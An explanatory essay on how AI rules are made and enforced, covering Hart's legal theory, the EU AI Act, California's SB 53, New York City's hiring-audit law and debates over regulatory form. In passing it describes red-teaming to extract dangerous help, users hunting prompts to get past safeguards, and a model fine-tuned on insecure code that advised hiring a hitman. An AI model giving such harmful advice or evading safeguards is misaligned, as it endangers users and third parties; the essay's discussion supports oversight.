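# How AI rules are made, enforced and revised, and what regulatory law teaches about it

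## What is the difference between a limit on AI and the institutions behind it?

AI regulation, the law that governs how companies build AI systems and how people may use them, is young. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) dates what may be the first example to May 2018, when a European Union data protection law gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, such as those about credit or benefits. By mid-2025, American state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills.

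Most of the argument over these laws is about limits, such as which uses to ban and how much risk to accept. A limit is a substantive rule, which tells the developers or users of AI what they must or must not do. For example, the EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces, one of nine prohibited practices on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Laws also contain procedural rules, which set out who may make, apply, enforce or change other rules, and how. For example, EU law allows the Commission, the EU's executive, to change the amount of computation at which an AI model comes under stricter duties. This power doesn't itself forbid anything, but which companies have those duties depends on how the Commission uses it.

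### Hart's primary and secondary rules

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart based his theory of law on a version of this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's primary rules require people to act, or refrain from acting, "whether they wish to or not". Secondary rules are rules about the primary ones. They set out how people can identify, introduce, change or repeal a primary rule, and how they can settle whether someone has broken it.

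To explain why a society would want secondary rules, Hart imagined one that had none, and so had no legislature, courts or officials. People there accept that theft and violence are wrong, and pressure from neighbours keeps most of them in line. Hart thought this could work only in a small, close-knit community in stable surroundings, and that anywhere else three defects would appear.

One problem is uncertainty. When people disagree about what the rules are or what a rule covers, they have no text or official to consult. A rule of recognition solves this by specifying the feature that identifies a valid rule, such as inscription on a public monument or, in a modern state, enactment by the legislature.

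The rules are also static. They change only as habits slowly become duties or old duties fade, and nobody has the power to repeal a rule when circumstances change. A rule of change solves this by giving some person or body that power.

Finally, enforcement is inefficient. Disputes over whether someone broke a rule drag on, and private attempts at punishment turn into feuds. Rules of adjudication give somebody the authority to settle these disputes, and most legal systems later add rules that reserve punishment to officials. Hart thought the lack of authoritative decisions was a much more serious defect than the lack of organised punishment, because many societies remedied the first long before the second.

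John Gardner's *Why Law Might Emerge* (2013) stresses that the story is a fable, not a claim about how any legal system began. It also explains that Hart's secondary rules include some duties as well as powers, provided that the duties regulate the working of other rules. In AI law, a developer's duty to send test results to an agency is a command to the developer, but its purpose is to let someone apply another rule, so it makes sense to count it as procedural.

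The fable fits AI imperfectly, because a country that passes an AI law already has a parliament and courts that the new law relies on. It is unclear whether these institutions are good enough for AI, and the easiest way to see the difficulty is to try applying a single limit.

### What one limit needs

Few people would object to "no model may materially help someone build a biological weapon" as a goal, but the rule lacks nearly everything an official would need to apply it.

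It needs a definition of material help, and drafters have already produced competing ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later repealed, covered models capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological and other weapons, as quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Hadfield's example of a suitable standard is that a model should not raise the risk that a non-state actor develops a bioweapon above the risk from existing non-AI methods and tools. These definitions would not cover the same models. Suppose a model saves a trained virologist six months of work but is useless to a novice. It would not lower the barrier for non-experts, but it could still fail Hadfield's standard, because a terrorist group might include a virologist.

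The rule then needs a test. Evaluators rely heavily on red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. Hadfield calls current methods "largely ad hoc" and contrasts them with drug trials, where companies can use established science to decide which risks to look for and how to do the statistics. The Biden order required developers of the largest models to disclose red-teaming results, but it did not specify which tests to run. Governments can be specific when they settle for a simpler test. A Chinese draft standard of 2024 required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". A question bank would probably be a poor measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, since a model can recite facts about a pathogen without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

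Whoever runs the test needs access to the model. A car regulator can buy a car and crash it, but a tester who sends questions to a chatbot over the internet sees only the answers. Hadfield lists what stays hidden: how often real users ask such questions, which filters or training steps shaped the reply, whether the company altered the model after the test, and even which of the company's models replied. The limit therefore depends on a legal power to inspect the company, or on a matching duty for the company to provide access.

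Someone must also decide what the results mean. Suppose novices using the model complete 30% more steps of a harmless stand-in procedure than novices using a search engine. An agency scientist, a judge, a paid auditor and the developer could each reach a different conclusion about whether that is material help, so what counts as "material" depends partly on who decides.

A finding of breach needs a sanction, usually a fine. An order to withdraw the model is stronger, but it achieves little once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone may have kept a copy. A developer who believes the tester misread the results needs a way to appeal, with rules on who hears the appeal, by what date, and whether the model stays on the market in the meantime. Without a final decision, the dispute can continue indefinitely, as disputes do in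 Hart's fable.

Last, there has to be a way to update the limit. The Institute for Law & AI cites the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercially available computers soon exceeded the threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, but eventually the unit of measurement became outdated too, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. In the bioweapon rule, the test would probably become outdated sooner than the prohibition. But sometimes lawmakers misjudge the harm. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour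 and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels.

Hadfield calls this supporting apparatus legal infrastructure: "the rules, institutions, and processes" that produce and implement substantive rules. It includes legislatures, courts and agencies, as well as company registers, where a plaintiff can find out whom to sue, and private bodies that write standards or inspect firms. Hadfield criticizes AI policy for largely taking this infrastructure for granted.

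### Frontier models and the four main laws

Recent laws single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to apply as a legal test, so legislators usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. The Illinois General Assembly used the same figure in its bill. The EU's threshold is 10^25, one-tenth as high.

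A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and others can check it. Its weakness, according to the Institute for Law & AI, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold. EU law partly allows for this. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the stricter class, but the Commission can also place a model there because of its capabilities or impact. California's legislators also saw the problem but left it for later. Their findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

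Four laws matter most in what follows.

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, puts duties on "high-risk" ones such as CV-sorting software, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists in a timeline updated in October 2026. The first bans have applied since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most other provisions since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

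California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act applies from 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties. It also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

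Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits don't start until 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the law is new in requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

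Unlike the bioweapon rule, SB 53 is mostly procedure and contains hardly any limits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, and the committee defined a catastrophe as over 50 people killed or $1 billion of damage. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

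### From statute to guidance

Legal rules come in several forms, which lawyers often rank from most to least authoritative. The bioweapon rule could have a part at each level. A statute would state the prohibition, an agency rule would define "material" and list the models covered, a technical standard would set out how to run the trial, a code of practice would describe how developers report the results, and guidance would give worked examples.

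A statute comes from a legislature. It is slow and politically difficult to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy than any rule below it and is harder to overturn in court.

An agency rule rests on delegation, a legislature's grant of power to another body to fill in or update the details. Agencies can hire specialists and usually act faster than a legislature, but the process can still be slow. An American federal agency must normally publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that getting from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the US Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on sales of AI chips to China. An agency cannot go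 beyond the power that the statute grants. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually written by a private standards body. Following one is typically voluntary, but a company that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. The Commission presents its code of practice for general-purpose models as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but European Parliament Research points out that following the code brings no such presumption. Guidance ranks below both standards and codes. For instance, the Commission's guidelines on the banned practices explain how it interprets the law and give examples.

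Who can change a number depends on where the drafter puts it on this ladder. California's threshold is in the statute, and the state's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on redefining whom the law covers. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027. It would have kept a second condition, a training cost above $100 million, in the statute, where only legislators could change it.

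In Europe, the technical standards beneath the AI statute have not moved faster than the statute itself, although one would expect them to. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. By then the EU's legislators had amended the statute, partly because the standards were late.

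## Why would well-chosen limits not be enough on their own?

The EU's late standards are one example of a general problem. A legislature can adopt a sensible limit and still depend on other people to make it usable. Hadfield thinks AI makes this dependence unusually deep. The argument comes down to five premises:

1. Private companies hold most of the knowledge that a government would need to write detailed limits.
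2. There is no settled science for evaluating what an AI system can do or how dangerous it is.
3. The technology changes faster than legislatures can pass and amend laws.
4. Someone other than the legislature will therefore fill in the details.
5. If the law does not choose who does this and how, the AI industry will.

If all five hold, a statute that contains only limits lets the companies it targets decide much of what those limits mean.

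AI companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, with little input from government. Hadfield calls this a democratic deficit. Under California's SB 53, for example, each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk. Hadfield considers private decisions less of a problem in food safety, where people understand the risks well. AI also has a technical deficit, a lack of established methods for measuring a particular system's risks and reliably reducing them. This makes the democratic deficit worse, because governments that can't write technical requirements tend to leave the job to industry.

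Drug companies and their regulators share a method for turning a vague demand for safety into a number, and Hadfield's comparison with drug trials shows that AI regulation lacks one. For example, a drug trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000. A regulator can use this arithmetic to decide how large a trial to require. Nobody can do the same calculation for a chatbot, because its users aren't a random sample from a known population, and some of them are searching hard for a prompt that gets past the safeguards.

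### How much can governments find out for themselves?

Better pay for government engineers wouldn't solve the knowledge problem Hadfield describes. Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements protect the methods behind the most advanced models, whereas many important earlier technologies had patents, which require inventors to disclose how their inventions work. Academics can't fill the gap by building their own frontier models, because training one cost tens of millions of dollars even in mid-2025, when Hadfield was writing. Only the companies have records of how millions of people use the models.

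Governments have tried to close the gap. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several countries, including Britain and the United States, set up AI safety institutes to study the risks of generative AI. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models. Some tests need no special access, so a public body can learn some things that companies have not chosen to disclose. For example, a tester can judge how likely a chatbot is to encourage self-harm by sending it prepared prompts and grading the replies.

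In 2026, the knowledge problem for AI regulators is mostly one of access. Outside testers need the company's cooperation for deeper tests. For instance, they can't normally switch off the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's computers, and Britain has no AI law that obliges developers to help. Tests also cover only part of what a rule-writer needs to know. To set a limit on manipulation by AI companions, a regulator would want to know what users ask and what replies they get.

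Evaluation wouldn't be a settled science even with full access, because evaluators lack a theory of what to look for. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers further trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure code. As expected, it learned to write insecure code, but it also advised a user unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. By Hadfield's account, nobody knew why. A tester who had checked only the model's code would have missed the harmful advice.

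Some of the best evidence for Hadfield's second premise comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticize the view that AI needs exceptional regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they argue that benchmarks often fail to measure what people take them to measure. A high score on a bar exam, for example, is weak evidence that a model can practise law. They also describe the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it was partly relying on the doctor's own diagnosis. Validation didn't catch this error, even though the tool was much simpler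 than a frontier model.

Hadfield's third premise is what scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. The EU's AI Act ran into it before it passed. The 2021 proposal followed product safety law and concentrated on particular uses of AI. ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything, came out while the Act was still being negotiated, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models in the last stages. They can't do this every few months, and delegating the details doesn't guarantee speed either. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, the main case study below, was proposed in early 2020 and passed by the city council in late 2021. The responsible agency then went through two rounds of rule-making and two delays, and the law took effect only in July 2023.

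### Who fills in the details?

The fourth premise is the least controversial, since legislatures leave details to others even when the technology hardly changes. The results of this delegation vary. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act so that, from January 2026, employers must tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. The legislature left the timing, content and delivery of the notice to a state agency. As of June 2026, the agency had postponed the process and had not finished its rules, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). For now, each employer has to decide for itself what counts as adequate notice.

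That supports the fifth premise, but the premise is too strong, because courts can fill gaps too. Hadfield mentions American lawsuits that blame chatbot companies for the suicides of young people, and a ruling in one of those cases could define a developer's duties without any new statute. But a court rules only after an injury and years of litigation, and until then the company follows its own reading of the law. A more defensible premise is that industry decides by default until someone else does.

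New York City's Local Law 144 is an unusually well-documented test of this. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates. The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum.

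The council left the detailed rules to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the department's rules in turn leave the auditor, or some standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer decides whether the law applies to its software at all.

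Wright and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *Null Compliance*. They trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

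These numbers don't prove that anyone broke the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore run identical software and only one of them need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Outsiders can't see how a hiring manager weighs a score, so Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An employer can properly say this as long as human managers play the predominant role in its decisions, according to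 the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*.

The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. But a much longer search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

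Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. Publishing a low impact ratio could lead to a federal investigation or a private lawsuit, either of which could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, may be a partial remedy. It requires notices but no audits, and Cunningham and Witt note that courts there may consider anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That could give employers a reason to test voluntarily.

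### A regulator on paper

New York City named an agency to fill in the details of Local Law 144, and the agency held public hearings and took comments. Its first proposed rule would have covered most automated hiring tools, and the final one was narrower, according to a Wall Street Journal report that NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, summarised in *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools covered. Choosing a procedure isn't enough to keep industry from writing the details, because the result also depends on who takes part and how much the agency knows.

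In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of this agency told a city council committee that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the job. The commissioner also said that the agency had received few complaints about the law.

An audit published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, helps explain the lack of complaints. It covered the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published material of 32 companies and found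 one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Another city office had technologists who could help, but the department didn't consult them when deciding whether a company might have broken the law. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Hadfield cites *Null Compliance* as evidence that governments haven't specified what companies must do even about algorithmic bias, where measurement methods are well established. That's a little unfair to New York, whose rules specify exactly how to calculate an impact ratio. But the case supports Hadfield's broader argument rather well, because the technical gaps were small and the law still produced few audits. The city had a usable statistic and ordinary software to apply it to, but employers controlled the law's scope and the agency wasn't equipped to challenge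 them.

The case is also evidence against relying on procedure alone. Local Law 144 requires a bias audit but sets no limit on bias. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even a fairly arbitrary one. They would also extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Both changes would improve the substantive rule, and together they would probably do more than any other single reform. But they wouldn't have fixed the hotline or helped the department notice the other 16 potential problems.

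### The case for relying on existing law

The strongest opponents of Hadfield's view accept that AI needs governing but deny that it needs much new regulatory machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development and adoption of products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. If AI spreads in the same way, regulators need to keep up with adoption rather than with the much faster progress on benchmarks, and the pacing problem shrinks.

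On this view, regulators already control the pace where mistakes are most dangerous, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does by supervising medical devices with AI in them. Governments can also respond to specific new dangers as they appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part, authorities introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Against bioterrorism, for example, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether or not the terrorist has used AI.

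The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), in comments to the White House's science office (2025), adds an economic argument. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already apply to AI, because they apply whatever tool a company uses. A new AI-specific rule imposes costs that are hard to reverse, and it may address the wrong problem. Waiting lets the government keep the chance to write a better rule once it knows more, a benefit economists call option value. ICLE cites as precedent a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight, in which Congress barred safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies went on to develop reusable rockets and private space stations, and the government now has years of flight data to base its rules on.

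This is a good argument for delaying detailed limits, but a weaker one for doing without new institutions. While Congress postponed the limits, the Federal Aviation Administration still licensed every launch and could investigate accidents, and operators had to disclose their vehicles' safety records. Without similar procedures for AI, a government that waits may not learn much. The passengers had also consented in writing to the risks, but the people whom an AI-assisted cyberattack might harm have not, so waiting is harder to justify if the harm could be large.

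ICLE's own examples also raise doubts about how well existing agencies adapt. In January 2018 General Motors asked the federal road safety agency to exempt a self-driving car from rules written for human drivers. The agency spent 15 months on the petition before asking for public comment, and GM withdrew it in 2020 before the agency had made a decision. The FDA has adapted better, but it did so by creating a new procedure, which lets makers of medical AI describe planned updates in advance, along with how they will test them, so that not every change needs a new review. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that agencies could modernise their rules if they hired more technologists. Both work for Norm Ai, an AI compliance company, so they have a stake in the subject, but New York's experience suggests that they are right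 about expertise.

### What if AI is less disruptive than Hadfield expects?

Hadfield replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that transformative AI is not a normal technology that "normal legal methods" can regulate on their own, because it will disrupt those methods too. For example, AI agents may soon sign contracts and hire people without close supervision, and a court would have trouble working out whom to hold responsible. Hadfield also responds to the comparison with electricity, pointing out that governments regulate electricity itself as well as the appliances that run on it. But the reply depends on AI developing as the people building and funding it expect. In mid-2025 Hadfield still called the feasibility of such agents "a question mark".

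The two sides disagree less about institutions than this exchange suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think some measures are worth having however AI turns out: transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour several competing regulators, much as Hadfield proposes competing private ones, although they warn that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They disagree with Hadfield about powers to keep a model off the market. Hadfield wants developers to register frontier models, so that a government could suspend the registration of a dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring licences to build or distribute powerful AI, partly because they think the state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of predictions that reasonable people reject.

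The slow-adoption argument doesn't fully cover misuse. A hospital needs years to reorganise around a new tool, but a criminal can use a capable model without reorganising anything. Narayanan and Kapoor answered a critic with a similar worry in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). The critic accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but thought its cyber and biological risks justified restricting what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied with the case for resilience and discussed why governments had been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance is a problem for their own position, which relies on governments doing ordinary preparation well. A review in the legal journal Jotwell observes that the slow-adoption argument also doesn't cover existing harms, such as deepfakes.

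If Narayanan and Kapoor are nevertheless right about the next twenty years, the pacing problem would be much milder, and legislatures could write more of the details themselves. Hadfield's more ambitious proposals, such as a public register of AI agents, could wait. The claims about knowledge and evaluation would lose some urgency but remain true, since companies could still keep their data secret and the technology could still be hard to test. The case for capable enforcement would hardly change, because Local Law 144 failed with hiring software, which is among the most normal uses of AI. But the remedy could be fairly modest, since New York mostly needed a clearer definition and an existing agency with the staff and legal powers to check what employers said.

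## Who should write the detailed requirements?

A competent city agency could have fixed New York's hiring law, but it is harder to say who should write detailed rules for frontier models. The answer depends partly on the form of the rules, because some forms require the regulator to know much more than other forms do.

### Four ways to write the same limit

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Under prescriptive regulation, the government specifies the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must take. Under performance-based regulation, the government sets a result, such as a maximum exposure of workers to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. Under management-based regulation, it requires the firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

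A fourth form is principles-based regulation, in which the government states a broad aim and the firm works out what that aim requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling motorists to "drive at a reasonable speed" instead of setting a limit of 70 miles an hour. Some scholars treat performance-based and management-based rules as varieties of principles-based regulation. The difference matters for AI because a performance-based rule, unlike a principle, needs a measurement.

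The bioweapon rule could take any of these forms:

| Form | How the rule might read | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Developers must delete papers on listed virology methods from the training data and block questions about listed pathogens. | Which steps make a model safe, for every model the rule covers |
| Performance-based | In a trial that follows the agency's protocol, novices using the model must complete at most 10% more steps of a harmless stand-in procedure than novices using a search engine. | How to measure dangerous help, and how much is too much |
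| Management-based | Developers must identify how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, write a plan to test for and reduce that risk, follow the plan and keep records. | What a competent plan looks like, and whether the company follows it |
| Principles-based | Developers must take reasonable care that no model materially helps anyone build a biological weapon. | Enough to judge each company's conduct case by case |

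The prescriptive version is the easiest to check, but a developer could obey it and still release a dangerous model. For instance, the model might work out a deleted method from textbooks that nobody had listed. Prescriptive rules can also backfire. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) discusses a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model could still discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban might stop developers from finding and fixing the problem.

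The performance-based version leaves the safeguards to the developer, who knows more about them, but the rule's effectiveness then depends on the trial. If success at the stand-in procedure poorly predicts success with a real pathogen, the 10% figure means little. The management-based version gives this technical work to the company, which may write an impressive plan that changes nothing. The principle is the easiest to draft and the slowest to go out of date. But a developer can't be sure what "reasonable care" means until an official or a court has ruled on a case, and with biological weapons the first case might follow an attack.

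### Which form suits frontier AI?

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on how alike the regulated firms are and how cheaply the government can measure the results it cares about. If firms are alike, officials can find one good method and require everyone to use it. If officials can measure results, they can set a target and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. Neither approach works well when firms differ and results are hard to measure, so the case for management-based regulation is strongest there.

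Officials can sometimes estimate a harm from something easier to measure. Coglianese and Lazer point out that officials can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without installing a detector. A compute threshold applies the same idea to AI, but much less reliably, because compute is only a rough indicator of capability, while the carbon in a tonne of fuel determines how much carbon dioxide it can produce.

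How alike frontier developers are is debatable. There are few of them, and they mostly train similar kinds of neural network, so they probably have more in common than American fruit juice makers. According to the FDA, no two juice makers use the same ingredients and techniques in identical facilities. But AI methods change within months, and Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as homogeneous only if its technology is also stable over time. Coglianese and Crum add that a uniform performance test is hard to design for a general-purpose model because people use it for very different things. They would still expect AI-assisted car brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes.

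Results are hard to measure. AI-assisted biological attacks are rare enough that a regulator can't compare developers by counting them. Chemical plants pose a similar problem, since serious accidents are rare and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely. The US workplace safety agency responded in 1992 with a management-based rule, which requires firms that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and audit their own compliance every three years.

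On this reasoning, management-based rules are a sensible starting point for frontier AI, and legislators have mostly chosen them. California's SB 53, for example, requires safety frameworks. Coglianese and Crum see the same approach in Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a high-risk system's life.

But other forms of regulation suit some parts of the problem. Thieves who want a model's weights pose much the same threat to every developer, and computer security is an older field than AI evaluation, so a government could probably prescribe some precautions now. Coglianese and Crum would allow a rule requiring chatbots to give crisis helpline details to users who ask how to harm themselves. The US Department of Agriculture already combines forms of regulation, requiring meat processors to write safety plans and also setting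 limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

Schuett and colleagues would start with principles for most requirements, have regulators and outside parties supervise developers closely, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. One of their stated assumptions is that regulators, despite limited expertise and access to information, can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. New York's experience suggests that this holds only when the assessors know what to look for, since the State Comptroller's staff found problems that the city agency had missed in the same material. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up the capacity to assess companies urgently.

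### What happened in other industries

The best evidence for management-based regulation comes from laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. In Massachusetts, a factory that used large quantities of these chemicals had to trace them through its processes, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The law didn't require the factory to carry out the plan, and the plan stayed secret.

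Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those under management-based laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that Bennear had earlier estimated the extra reduction under the same laws at nearly 60,000 pounds.

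A plan nobody has to follow can still reduce pollution, perhaps because looking for cleaner processes costs money and managers don't look until a law makes them. Once they have paid for the search, they would adopt any change that also saves money.

The planning laws may not have caused the whole reduction in releases. Speir, in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of the book that contains Bennear's earlier work, points out that states with these laws had lower releases before the laws took effect. This is less of a problem for the 2007 study, which compares changes in releases rather than levels. But that comparison is valid only if both groups of plants would have followed similar trends without the laws, and states that were already cleaner may have been improving for other reasons. The release figures also come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory.

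Other management-based schemes have a mixed record. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in the late 1990s, but many of their improvements came before it started. Speir describes a study of 14 pulp mills in which the biggest gains over time came when governments tightened pollution limits. Management still mattered, since mills run by the most committed managers produced a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills whose managers complied reluctantly. Coglianese and Nash conclude that governments should use management-based strategies more, but not as the mainstay of environmental protection.

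If the same holds for AI, a duty to plan should lead developers to make cheap improvements, such as adding a filter nobody had thought to install. It is much less likely to make a company delay the release of a profitable model by six months, which might be necessary after a bad result on a bioweapon test.

Inspectors also have to look beyond the plan. In the early years of American safety plans for fish, FDA inspectors visited each processor about once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms have little reason to list a hazard that inspectors wouldn't spot, especially if it is expensive to fix. If an AI regulator only read safety frameworks, AI developers would likewise have little reason to list such hazards.

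Performance-based regulation can also fail, as it did in New Zealand. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed local by-laws with a national code that specified the results buildings had to achieve. For example, walls had to keep out rain, and structural parts had to last at least 50 years. Builders could use any design that a council or private certifier accepted as meeting the code. During the 1990s, many built houses with plaster-style cladding directly over untreated pine frames, leaving no gap for water to drain. Rain got in and the frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

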